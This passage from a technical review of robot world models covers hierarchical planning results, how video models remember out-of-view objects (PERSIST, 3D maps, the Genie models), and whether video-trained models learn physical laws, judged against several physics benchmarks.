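Of the three systems' papers, only HWM's reports control of a real robot. In the *V-JEPA 2* experiments described earlier, people supplied pictures of the intermediate steps for picking up and placing objects. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* repeats this kind of task with only a picture of the final goal. The single-level planner failed in all 100 attempts. With a high-level model to supply subgoals, the arm succeeded in 70% of attempts with a cup and 60% with a box. When a person supplied the intermediate pictures, both planners succeeded in 80% of attempts with each object. The low-level world model was therefore good enough for most of these tasks, and the single-level planner failed because it had no subgoals. Adding the high-level model also raised the number of successful attempts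 at opening and closing drawers from 10 to 25 out of 35.

These are good results, but repeated attempts add little evidence. Each object had ten start and goal arrangements with five attempts at each, and attempts at the same arrangement nearly always ended the same way. The high-level model also needed macro-actions of the right size, and four numbers worked best. Macro-actions with too few numbers could not describe a workable plan, and those with too many led to subgoals that the low-level planner could not reach.

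Zhang and colleagues tested H-JEPA on real robot video, but no robot carried out its plans. They compared the gripper's planned path with the human operator's in 16 DROID recordings of about seven seconds each. A score of 0% means the plan was no better than keeping the arm still, and 100% means it matched the operator's path. Planning with two levels scored higher than planning with one and used less computation, and H-JEPA scored higher than HWM. For one two-level model, scores on individual recordings ranged from 0% to 75%. When they checked this measure on the simulated cube task, every plan below a certain score failed to grasp the cube, but so did most plans above it.

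The ID-WM paper reports only simulations. None of the three papers shows a real robot completing a task as long as crossing a kitchen, opening a cupboard and bringing back a mug. HWM's high-level model for the real arm learned from stretches of at most four seconds. When H-JEPA plans, each level starts from the current observation alone, so a mug that has gone out of view is missing from the plan at every timescale.

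## How can a world model remember what is out of view?

A robot can plan with a mug it can no longer see only if its world model has kept some record of the mug. What the record must contain depends on what happens while things are out of view. If the robot turns from the cupboard to the sink and back, the cupboard should look the same as before (a *revisit*). If it puts the mug in the left cupboard and shuts the door, the mug should still be there when the door next opens (a *lasting change*). If it leaves the tap running and walks away, the sink should go on filling (an *unseen event*).

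A stored picture is enough when the agent returns to a room where nothing has happened. If something has changed permanently, the model has to replace the old picture, or at least use the newer one. If something happens out of view, no stored picture is right, so the model has to keep simulating the sink while it is unseen.

The belief update from the first section covers all three cases, because it carries the whole state forward at every step, including the parts the camera can't see. It also makes old information less certain. If someone else in the house has a 1% chance of moving the mug in any given minute, the robot should be 99% sure after one minute that the mug hasn't moved, and only 55% sure after an hour.

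### Why stable video is not enough

A generator can produce stable video for a long time without any record of what is out of view. If the camera moves down a corridor and never turns round, each new frame only has to fit the last few. But Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, reports that Oasis, a Minecraft-like game in which a neural network generates every frame, loses the player's surroundings and invents a new world when the player looks straight up at the sky or down at the ground. The new world may look as stable as the old one.

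Common video scores can miss this failure. One of them, the *Fréchet video distance* (FVD), measures how much the features of generated clips differ, as a group, from those of real clips, so lower is better. Garcin, Walker and colleagues (2026) used it in *Beyond Pixel Histories* to evaluate PERSIST, a world model that keeps a 3D scene. They cut each rollout into 16-frame clips, which last two-thirds of a second at 24 frames a second. A clip that short will hardly ever show a cupboard both before the camera turns away and after it returns, so a model could score well even if the cupboard changed colour each time it was out of view.

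### A window of past frames

The simplest memory is a window of recent frames. A transformer cuts each frame into patches and stores a list of numbers, called a *token*, for each patch. To generate a new frame, it uses *attention*, comparing each new token with every stored token and drawing most on the ones that match best. Everything inside the window stays available in detail.

Keeping this detail takes a lot of computation. One minute of video at 24 frames a second is 1,440 frames, or 368,640 tokens if each frame takes 256. Comparing every token with every other takes about 136 billion comparisons in each layer of the network. A two-minute window takes four times as many.

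Training on whole clips requires all of those comparisons, but generation can require fewer. If the model has already stored its tokens for the past minute, one new frame needs 256 × 368,640 comparisons, or about 94 million per layer, and doubling the span only doubles this number. A real-time generator must still do this 24 times a second, and a diffusion model may repeat it for each denoising step. Sampling fewer frames reduces the computation more. At the four frames a second that the robot model in *V-JEPA 2* uses, a minute is 61,440 tokens, and comparing them all takes a thirty-sixth of the computation needed at 24 frames a second. But the model may then miss fast movements that happen between frames.

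Garcin and colleagues put the practical limit for most such models at a few seconds of video. Once a frame is older than that, the model loses everything in it. This probably explains the failure in Oasis, where the window contains only sky after the player has looked at the sky for a few seconds. Even a window long enough to include the running tap would not be enough to determine the water level. The model would have to work out how full the sink should be from the time elapsed, which it can learn only from recordings in which someone leaves a tap running and comes back.

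### Recurrent states and state-space layers

A recurrent model's running summary has a fixed length, so each step costs the same after an hour as after a second.

The difficulty is fitting enough information into the summary. Ha and Schmidhuber's model uses 64 numbers per frame, so a minute of video at 24 frames a second takes 92,160 numbers. A summary of 4,096 numbers has room for fewer than three per frame. Most frames repeat what the previous one showed, so a good summary can be far smaller than the video. But the model has to make the summary before anyone asks for the mug, and each later update can overwrite what the summary held.

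A *state-space layer* is a recurrent memory with a simpler update. In its basic form,

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ,  yₜ = C hₜ,

where x is the input, h the memory and y the output. A determines how much of the old memory survives each step, B what the layer writes, and C what it reads out. Because the update is linear, a computer can process a long recording in parallel during training, and the work grows in proportion to the recording's length instead of its square.

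If A is a single number, 0.99, a memory fades to about one two-millionth of its original strength over a minute of video at 24 frames a second. If A is 0.999, 24% of the memory survives, but so does 24% of everything else from that moment, and the model has to pick out the mug from all of it. Many newer versions let A and B depend on the input, so the layer can hold its memory steady while nothing relevant happens. Developers can also combine state-space layers with a short attention window, which supplies recent detail.

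None of these memories will retain the mug unless training rewards remembering it. If training clips last four seconds, like those in *V-JEPA 2*, a mug that leaves the image for a minute never reappears within a clip, so forgetting it doesn't raise the loss.

### Retrieving old frames by camera position

A model can also save every frame outside the network and look up a few when it needs them. WorldMem, which Garcin and colleagues compared with PERSIST, saves each frame with the camera's position and direction. Before it generates a new frame, it finds stored frames from closely matching viewpoints and uses them as a guide. When the robot turns back to the cupboard, WorldMem retrieves images from the last time the robot faced it, even if that was an hour ago.

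Searching saved frames by camera position works well for recalling a place, but poorly for tracking changes to it. Suppose the robot saved 100 frames of the left cupboard while it was empty, and five more after putting the mug in. All 105 match the viewpoint equally well, and most of them show no mug. Preferring newer frames would fix this case, but it wouldn't help with the sink, because no saved frame shows how full it is now. Retrieval also depends on an accurate camera position, since a large enough error brings back frames of the neighbouring cupboard.

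Garcin and colleagues object that each frame gives only a partial view from one place at one time, and that many frames repeat each other. As the collection grows, useful frames become harder to find.

### PERSIST's 3D scene

PERSIST predicts how a 3D scene changes and then draws the part that the camera sees. Garcin and colleagues built it for Luanti, an open-source game made of cubic blocks, like Minecraft. Its scene is a cube of space centred on the player, 48 blocks on each side, which an encoder compresses to a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 latent cells. Each new frame takes four steps:

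1. A diffusion model predicts the whole scene at the next moment, including the parts behind the player. Its inputs are recent scenes, camera positions, video frames and the player's actions.
2. A smaller network predicts the camera's position, direction and field of view.
3. Graphics code projects the scene onto the screen. For each small patch of the image, it lists the blocks along the line of sight, nearest first, with their distances.
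4. A second diffusion model generates the frame from this list and adds texture, lighting and other details that the blocks don't specify.

PERSIST's scene model uses only the last 8 frames, a third of a second of video, and its frame generator uses only the last 16. The long-term memory is the scene, which passes from one step to the next. PERSIST is in effect a recurrent model whose summary of the past is arranged as a 3D space, so the camera's position determines which part to read.

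This memory can represent unseen events because the training data covered what was out of the player's view. Garcin and colleagues recorded 460 hours of play in randomly generated worlds, and the game engine supplied the true blocks around the player for every frame. Errors about blocks behind the player therefore raised the training loss just as errors about blocks in front did. In an ordinary video model, a mistake about something out of view doesn't raise the loss until the camera returns to it.

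The researchers tested PERSIST in worlds it had not seen, against versions of Oasis and WorldMem that they trained on the same data. Over the first 200 frames, Oasis had an FVD of 409, WorldMem 358 and PERSIST 129 (lower is better). Over 600 frames, Oasis rose to 875 and PERSIST only to 148. WorldMem scored worse than PERSIST even though it was given 400 real frames to fill its memory and PERSIST started from one. These scores come from clips of two-thirds of a second, so they are better evidence that PERSIST resists drift than that it remembers places. One variant that followed the true camera path had an FVD nearly as good as PERSIST's, even though the player sometimes floated or passed through walls.

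In a more direct test of memory, 28 people rated more than 800 videos from 1 to 5. Their instructions for temporal consistency were to deduct points if objects disappeared or changed when the player returned to a place. The table gives the average ratings for four patterns of movement. In the last column, PERSIST received the true 3D scene at the start instead of inferring it from one image.

| Movement | Oasis | WorldMem | PERSIST | PERSIST with true starting scene |
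|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free play | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Circling a point | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Backwards, with turns | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Forwards, with turns | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

PERSIST scored higher than the other models in every pattern, but its ratings were still low, and raters consistently preferred real game footage. This comparison is also less controlled than the FVD comparison, because raters saw Minecraft footage from the original versions of Oasis and WorldMem but Luanti footage from PERSIST. Real footage from the two games received similar ratings, however. WorldMem scored below Oasis in three of the four patterns, even with 600 real frames in its memory. Its poorer image quality may have lowered its consistency ratings too.

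The evidence on unseen events consists of examples. In one, a cave fills with water while the player looks elsewhere. In another, water from out of view flows onto the player about six seconds into the rollout. A player who walks backwards can also bump into a tree that isn't in the image. Garcin and colleagues report that off-screen events "sometimes" have on-screen effects, but they don't report how often those effects are correct.

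A 3D scene can also lose things. In one 83-second rollout, a tree trunk vanished after 28 seconds and left its leaves hanging in the air. Several wooden blocks appeared from nowhere at 37 seconds, and the player passed through a block at 69 seconds. But a developer can find such an error in the scene and correct it by hand. Garcin and colleagues paused rollouts, added trees or changed the terrain, and let PERSIST continue from the edited scene.

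PERSIST drops anything more than about 24 blocks away along any axis, so it has to generate a distant house again when the player returns. The researchers suggest saving distant parts of the scene in a 3D store, which would hold each place once instead of in hundreds of overlapping frames. PERSIST is also slow. A smaller version took 2.7 seconds per frame on one graphics card, compared with 3.0 for Oasis and 6.4 for WorldMem. A faster setting took 0.9 seconds but produced somewhat worse images.

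### A 3D map for indoor robots

*Learning 3D Persistent Embodied World Models* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2025) gave a video generator a map of the building around it. The team worked in Habitat, a simulator for indoor robots, with about 1,000 scanned buildings and 50,000 recorded routes. The map covers 64 by 64 metres, in cells 25 centimetres wide and deep and one metre high. Each filled cell holds 384 numbers that describe how its contents look.

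The system writes to the map and reads from it in a loop:

1. The video generator takes the current image, the planned movement and the map, and produces a short video with a depth for every pixel.
2. A pretrained image network called DINOv2 computes features for each frame.
3. The depth and the camera position determine which cell each feature belongs to. If several views fall in one cell, the map keeps the largest value of each feature.
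4. For the next video, the generator uses attention to look up the map cells that bear on each part of the image.

The researchers tested revisits by moving the camera away and then reversing its movements. They scored how similar the image features were between the first and second views of the same place, with 100 meaning identical. Without a memory, the generator scored 63.4. Stored snapshots raised the score to 69.4, a map in a system without depth to 77.8, a 2D map to 79.2, and the full 3D map to 81.7. Most of the gain therefore came from having any map, and using a 3D map instead of a 2D one added 2.5 points.

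This test gives a higher score to a model that shows the same thing twice. If a tap had been running while the sink was out of view, a model that correctly showed a full sink would score lower than one that repeated the old view. A test of unseen events would need to return to the sink after different delays, such as 10 and 60 seconds, with the true water level known for each. To test lasting changes, a researcher could compare two runs that differ only in which cupboard the robot puts the mug in.

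Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their map doesn't represent changes over time, such as moving cars or people walking around a house. The rule for combining views may make this worse because it takes a maximum, which never goes down. If the system merges new views with old ones in the same way, a mug's features will stay in the old cell after the mug has moved. The system also adds its own generated frames to the map, so mistakes in those frames can persist too, such as a painting generated on a wall that doesn't have one.

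The cells are also large for kitchen work. A mug, the glass beside it and the plate on the shelf above can all fall into one cell, whose 384 numbers have to represent everything in it. A map like this is better suited to navigating between rooms than to reaching into a cupboard.

### How much memory helps planning

Zhou and colleagues also used their model to choose routes. NoMaD, an existing navigation policy, proposed several routes to the place shown in a goal picture. The world model generated a video of each route, and the system chose the one whose video ended with the frame most like that picture. The table shows how closely the robot's final position and direction matched the correct ones. Higher scores are better.

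| Routes compared | Without map | With map |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59.7 ± 3.5 | 62.5 ± 3.5 |
| 16 | 68.7 ± 1.4 | 70.8 ± 1.7 |

NoMaD alone scored 36.8, so comparing routes in a world model helped a great deal. The map added two or three points, which is about the size of the uncertainty, while doubling the number of routes added eight or nine. The map probably added little partly because each video was only eight frames long, so the planner seldom needed anything that had been out of view for long. When the researchers replaced NoMaD's proposals with a search over actions, the score reached 87.5 after about 720 rounds. They compared this with choosing among NoMaD's routes, so the difference reflects the search method rather than memory.

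Memory should matter more when success depends on something the robot can't see. Suppose a mug is in one of ten identical cupboards. A robot that remembers where the mug is opens one door, while a robot that doesn't remember must search, opening 5.5 doors on average if it never rechecks one. A useful experiment would vary how long ago the robot last saw the mug and count the doors it opens. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Garcin and colleagues tested how planning changes with how far back a memory reaches, so their results don't show how much memory a robot needs.

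Good memory also doesn't guarantee good decisions. In *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) treat keeping a consistent state, predicting the effects of actions and improving behaviour as separate abilities that each need their own evidence.

### Genie 2, 3 and 4

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate explorable worlds from a text prompt or an image, and their releases are a public record of how memory has developed in large video generators. That record covers two lengths of time that can be confused. *Session length* is how long a user can keep exploring a world, and *memory span* is how long something can stay out of view and still come back correctly. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) warns of a similar confusion in research on language-model agents, where people often treat task length, the amount of text a model can process at once and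 the persistence of its memory as one property.

| Model | Announced | Stated session length | Stated memory span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | up to a minute, mostly 10–20 seconds in the examples | none given |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | a few minutes | up to about a minute |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | around a minute | none given |

Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) reported in *Genie 2* that their model could correctly redraw parts of a world after they had been out of view. In practice, it often went wrong well before its one-minute limit, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds*.

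*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) makes the clearest claim about memory. It reports that the model's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and that the model's visual memory reaches back as far as one minute. The model has no explicit 3D map and generates each frame from the frames and actions before it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe its consistency as emerging from training. At 24 frames a second, one minute is 1,440 frames, the same number as in the window example, but they don't explain how the model handles so many.

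In one Genie 3 demonstration, trees beside a building look the same each time they come back into view over 40 seconds. In another, described in heise online's *Genie 3*, a character paints a wall, turns away, and turns back to find the paint in the same place. Neither demonstration includes something that should have changed while it was out of view. In January 2026, *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced that Google was opening a prototype to subscribers in the United States, who could then try such cases themselves.

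In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) highlighted the model's sound, physics and natural human motion. Google DeepMind's web page for the model, also titled *Genie 4*, lists object permanence among its limitations because it can "shift or drift over time". The problem becomes more noticeable in longer simulations, after several complex edits and when the user moves around a scene. The page gives around a minute of continuous interaction, while Yang (2026), in the Chinese news report *谷歌新一代世界模型 Genie 4 发布，可生成 120 秒时长内容*, gives two minutes, up from one. Neither figure shows whether Genie 4 remembers more than Genie 3, because both are session lengths and a two-minute session could run on a memory of ten seconds.

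Text may give Genie 4 a new source of memory. DeepMind uses its Gemini language models to help keep each simulation coherent, and in one robotics example Gemini writes a plan that Genie 4 receives as text captions. Text can store a fact such as "the tap is running" in a few words and for as long as necessary. DeepMind does not say whether Genie 4 uses text this way, and a caption alone would not determine how full the sink is.

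### Explicit 3D memory and things that move

Explicit 3D memory has clear advantages for remembering places. It stores each place once, its size doesn't grow with the length of the session, and the model can find the right part of it from the camera's position alone. Zhou and colleagues' results support this, since the maps scored higher than the snapshots on revisits.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter argue for the other approach, saying that Genie 3's worlds are much more dynamic and varied than those of methods that need an explicit 3D representation, because it generates them frame by frame. This is a fair criticism of a static map like Zhou and colleagues', but it applies less to PERSIST, which predicts changes throughout its scene. Both of these systems still store their memory by location, so when a cupboard door swings open, for example, the model has to clear the cells where the door was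 and fill the ones where it is now. Nothing in the grid records that these cells belong to the same door, which leaves room for errors like the vanishing tree trunk.

A memory that stores separate objects would need to change only the door's angle. But it would first have to recognise the door as an object, and soft materials would still be difficult to represent. A tea towel can fold into countless shapes, so a single position and angle can't describe it, and water in a sink has no fixed shape. Luanti avoids most of these problems because its world, including its water, consists of blocks.

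The most serious obstacle to using PERSIST's method in a real kitchen is the training data. Its scene model learned about unseen events because the game engine recorded what was happening behind the player. A robot's camera doesn't record the sink while it points at the cupboard. Garcin and colleagues propose using models that estimate 3D shape from ordinary images, which would remove the need for a game engine, but those models can recover only what a camera has recorded. Developers could place fixed cameras around the kitchen during training to record the sink filling up while the robot is across the room.

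## Do models trained on video learn physical laws?

A video shows what happened but not the physical law behind it. A person who knows how gravity works can predict how long a mug takes to fall from any height, while a model that has only stored examples of falling mugs may do equally well at familiar heights but badly at others. To find out whether a model has learned the law, we have to test it on cases unlike those in its training videos.

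Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, set out what such a test has to detect. In classical mechanics, a list of hidden quantities z, such as positions and velocities, changes by a fixed rule from one frame to the next:

zₜ₊₁ ≈ zₜ + δ F(zₜ),

where F is the law and δ is the time between frames. The camera turns each z into an image. A model that has learned F can start from any z, so it should be right when familiar objects appear in new combinations, and also when a speed or size lies outside the range of the training videos. Accuracy on new examples from inside that range is weaker evidence, because a model can achieve it by blending similar cases.

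### Simulated balls

Kang and colleagues trained video diffusion models from scratch on videos of balls that roll at constant speed, collide or fall in a curve. The videos came from a 2D simulator, so the researchers knew the exact laws behind the motion. Each model received three frames, enough to work out a ball's velocity, and generated the rest of a 32-frame video. The researchers then used software to measure the balls' velocities in the generated frames.

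The models were nearly perfect when sizes and speeds were within the training range. For a ball at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters and 3 million training videos had a velocity error of 0.012, close to the measuring software's own error of 0.010. With sizes or speeds outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data did not reliably reduce it. A smaller model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A larger model, with 456 million parameters, did no better.

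Results were more hopeful for new combinations of objects. Each video shows a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as bars and jars, falling and colliding. Of the 70 possible combinations, the researchers kept ten for testing. People counted the generated videos that looked physically impossible.

| Model size | Combinations in training | Impossible videos, familiar combinations | Impossible videos, new combinations |
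|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

Each combination came with 100,000 videos, so the more varied training sets were also larger. Another experiment tested the effect of variety alone by keeping the total number of videos the same. The researchers trained models on slow and fast balls but left out the speeds in between. Given a ball at a missing speed, a model tended to speed it up or slow it down to a speed from the training data, which breaks the law of inertia. Adding back part of the missing range reduced these errors.

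Kang and colleagues conclude that the models match a new case to the nearest training case. In one test, they trained a model on videos of fast balls and mirror images of those videos, so that balls moved both left and right. When they then gave the model a slow ball moving right, the ball sometimes reversed direction. In another test, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. When given a blue ball, the model turned it into a square, and it kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 test cases. Across such tests, colour had the most influence on the match, followed by size, velocity and shape. Nearly the reverse order would be better for planning, since a mug's colour has no effect on how it falls.

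These were small models from 2024. The test is hard to repeat on large public models because they often fail to produce the requested event. *PhysWeep* (2026) asked the generator LTX-Video for pendulums with swing rates outside the study's familiar range, and got one usable clip from 110 attempts. Newer models that take actions as input show the same weakness. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) tested one on tasks such as pouring water and moving cloth. The model did well inside its training range and worse outside it, especially with objects that deform on contact, particles, and many-jointed bodies.

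A model may also encode more about physics than its generated videos show. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that the internal states of video diffusion models can be used to tell whether a video is physically plausible, even when the models generate videos that break physical laws. This might help reject bad predictions, but a planner that relies on the generated video still gets the wrong outcome.

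### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied the gap between prediction and law without any images. They trained a transformer on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

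In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton then explained the ellipses with a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with ellipses. Vafa and colleagues tested which kind of knowledge their model had:

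1. They made up a small task whose answers depend only on the true state of a solar system, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They fine-tuned the trained model on a few examples of the task.
3. They looked at its answers for other orbits. If the model organises orbits by their physical state, similar states should receive similar answers.
4. They repeated this with 100 tasks and compared the answers with those of a reference model that receives the true state.

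The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict forces. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used *symbolic regression*, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find a force law that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, three of which left out distance. The reference model's predictions produced Newton's law every time.

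The experiment shows that near-perfect prediction does not guarantee knowledge that transfers to a closely related question. The model may still have information about forces that fine-tuning on a few examples failed to draw out. Part of the test may also have been unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the transformer could hardly infer it. The reference model received the masses directly. But the missing masses would not explain why some formulas ignored distance, which the transformer could work out from the coordinates.

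Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code, so the model had to learn from data which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues represented coordinates as plain numbers instead, and added noise to the past positions during training to limit drift. They then varied how many past positions the model could use.

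Newton's law needs only two. For a planet at position r, with a short time Δt between observations and a sun of mass M,

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − Δt² GM rₜ / |rₜ|³.

The first two terms repeat the last step, and the third bends the path toward the sun. When the model could use only two positions, a linear formula could predict the force from its internal state with an R² of 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the R² for the dimensions of the ellipse was 0.998. The same architecture had therefore learned something like Newton's method of computing the force when it had two positions, and something like Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse when it had 100.

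Liu and colleagues' result only partly answers Vafa and colleagues. Their data were simpler, with every planet orbiting the same sun, and they showed that the model represents force but not that it can apply force to a new task. They also found that the ellipse-fitting version predicted positions more accurately, because a hundred noisy positions determine an ellipse more precisely than two determine a velocity. Training only for accurate prediction can therefore favour a model that hasn't learned the law. If a spacecraft fired its engine, an ellipse fitted to its whole earlier path would be wrong, while the force-based method would need only two positions from after the burn.

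### Benchmarks for physics in generated video

Nobody knows the exact z behind a video of a real kitchen, so benchmarks judge physical correctness less directly. Physics-IQ compares generated video with footage of 66 real experiments, such as a tennis ball hitting a rubber duck, each filmed twice from three angles. An image-to-video model receives one frame and a text description, and generates the next five seconds. Software then measures how closely the movement in the generated video matches the footage in place, time and amount, and also compares the frames pixel by pixel.

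Real experiments never repeat exactly, so *Physics IQ Benchmark* scores a generated video relative to how closely two real takes of the same experiment match. If the two real takes overlap by 0.8 and the generated video overlaps with the first by 0.4, that part of the score is 0.5. On the original leaderboard, the best model scored 29.5% and OpenAI's Sora, known for its realistic video, scored 10.0%.

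Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-IQ Verified* that 69 of the 198 test videos had unclear text descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They corrected both problems and changed the scoring to give every experiment equal weight. After these changes, Wan 2.2 fell from first to third of the six models tested, behind Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo 1.5. Sora 2 came fifth and P-Video last. The earlier ranking had evidently depended partly on how each model handled vague descriptions. For example, when given the original description of a motionless rubber duck, Wan 2.2 added a hand that reached in and touched the duck.

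Even the corrected score can mislead, because it measures whether movement happens in the right place, regardless of its cause. A ball that passes through the duck can still cover many of the right pixels, while a physically possible bounce in another direction scores badly. The score may also depend on more than the video generator. *Cosmos 3* (2026), Nvidia's report on its newer world models, includes Physics-IQ runs in which a separate reward model picks the best of several videos.

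*IntPhys 2* (2025) instead tests whether a model can tell possible events from impossible ones, using pairs of videos. One video might show a solid object stopping at an obstacle, and the other the object passing through. The pairs cover four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move without jumps and don't pass through each other. The usual measure is surprise, the gap between what the model predicted and what the video shows next. A model passes if the gap is larger for the impossible video. Humans were almost always right, while most models did no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

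However, *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that most tests add up surprise over large parts of the image or long stretches of time, so the total may come from something other than the impossible event. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) compared models' surprise at an impossible jump with their surprise at a harmless change of colour. In a two-room task, LeWorldModel's surprise was only 1.3 times as high for the jump as for the colour change, while the ratio was 7.5 for a model trained to compare the results of different actions.

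Another way to test whether a model has learned physics is to read its internal state instead of measuring its surprise. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) tried this with a large V-JEPA 2 encoder on the IntPhys 2 videos. A simple classifier distinguished possible from impossible events with about 58% accuracy. Accuracy was about 98% for identifying which of four visual styles a video had, so the encoder clearly captured visual detail. Even passing the test of possible and impossible events would show only that a model can recognise an impossible event, not that it can predict the right one.

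The cheapest method is to ask a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) to judge the video. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five laws it obeys; for example, objects must not float or pass through each other. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) generates questions about each requested scene and has a model answer them. On its physics questions, Sora 2 scored 0.69 out of 1, Google's Veo 3 scored 0.68 and Nvidia's Cosmos 2.5 scored 0.46. Sora 2 does fairly well by this method, but it came fifth of six when Rädsch and colleagues compared generated videos with film. The questions check the video for obvious errors, while Physics-IQ tests whether it shows what actually happened, which is closer to what a planner needs.

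Model judges are also unreliable on physics. When GPT-5.5 answered the questions, its physics scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human ratings, compared with 0.68 for its scores on whether the right actions took place. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on more than 3,300 numerical questions about videos and found that they relied more on remembered facts than on the video. A judge that does this could approve an ordinary event even when the video shows it incorrectly. Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench* describes another 2026 study, Physion-Eval, in which people could find a physical error in the vast majority of generated videos, but the best model judge caught only a fraction of them.

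Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable, even when the benchmarks have nearly the same name. *Phantom* (2026) reports that one version of Wan 2.2 scored 25.2 for physical common sense on VideoPhy and 69.2 on VideoPhy-2. *Apple-π* combines a model judge with measurements based on physical laws, and the best video model tested on it scored 0.473.

Text descriptions can also give away the answer. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that if the prompt asks for a falling apple, nobody can tell whether the model made it fall because of gravity or because of the prompt. Rädsch and colleagues therefore require descriptions to specify the set-up without revealing what happens next.

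### What a camera cannot measure

Better benchmarks would not help with quantities that are missing from the images. An opaque carton of milk looks the same full or empty, but a robot has to grip the full one harder. Suppose two fingers press on opposite sides of an object, each with force N. Friction holds the object up if

2μN ≥ mg,

where m is the object's mass, g is the strength of gravity (about 9.8) and μ measures how much the surfaces resist sliding. A dry mug with a mass of 0.3 kilograms and a μ of 0.5 needs about 2.9 newtons from each finger. If it also contains 0.3 kilograms of coffee, it needs 5.9. If the surface is wet and μ falls to 0.25, the required force doubles again. From the side, all of these mugs can look alike until one of them slips.

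Video contains some physical information that a still image lacks. A mug sliding to a stop on a level counter slows down at a rate of μg, so a video of it contains enough information to work out the coefficient of friction, μ. But it doesn't reveal the mug's mass, which cancels out of the calculation. If every mass and every force in the scene doubled, the video would look the same. A robot that measures how hard it pushes can work out the mass, because mass is force divided by acceleration. Touch sensors can also detect a slip before it becomes visible.

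Even visible details may be too small for a model to use. Kang and colleagues found cases in which whether a ball fit through a gap depended on a difference of about one pixel, and their model produced a believable video with the wrong outcome. When a robot grasps a mug, the gripper often blocks the camera's view, but a touch sensor would detect whether there was contact.

People at several Chinese robotics companies have argued for using touch and force data. Huxiu's *六条路线，一个共识* (2026) reports on a forum in Shanghai where Wang Hao of X Square Robot expressed 90% confidence that learning physics from video alone has serious problems. Shen Yujun of Robbyant predicted that touch would distinguish physical world models from video generators. Ren Guanghui of AgiBot described robot videos generated by Sora and Cosmos 3 in which objects stuck to a gripper that had not closed on them. These are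 opinions from people building such systems, none of whom cited an experiment comparing a world model with and without touch.

There is a little indirect evidence that learning physics may take more than video. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues this and tests it with IntPhys 2. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* mentions that a model trained on SAYCam, a set of videos from cameras worn by young children, had limited performance on IntPhys 2. Children also handle the objects they see, so the lack of touch data could explain this result, but so could SAYCam's small size by current standards. Touch data is hard to collect because the internet has plenty of video but almost no recordings of contact force.

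### Adding physics to a video model

The most direct remedy that still relies on video is more varied data. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that adding new combinations and filling gaps in the range of speeds helps more than recording more of the same. A household dataset built this way would include full and empty mugs, wet and dry ones, and failed grasps. But the amount of data needed to cover the combinations grows quickly. Eight factors, such as mass, friction and grip position, with ten values each, give 100 million combinations.

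Developers can also reward a generator for physically correct video after its main training. Work of this kind from 2025, which *PhysResponse* (2026) cites, uses rewards that software can check against Newton's laws. For a falling object, such a check could track its height y and test whether

yₜ₊₁ − 2yₜ + yₜ₋₁

stays the same from frame to frame, as it does under constant acceleration. This check alone would be a poor reward, because it also gives full marks to a mug that hangs motionless in the air. A second check on the size of the acceleration would fix that. Every such reward covers only the law that someone wrote down, and training can exploit whatever it leaves out, as planners exploit errors in a world model.

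A more thorough approach builds the law into the model, as Chen, Zhan and colleagues did to limit drift. Cui and Ma (2026), in *Physically Native World Models*, propose this kind of structure for world models in general. With positions q, momenta p and a learned energy function H, its equations are:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

These are Hamilton's equations. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the energy is H = p²/2m + kq²/2. The first equation then gives the velocity, p/m, and the second gives the pull of the spring, −kq. The energy can't change, because

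dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0,

whatever function H the network has learned. An ordinary network would have to learn this from examples.

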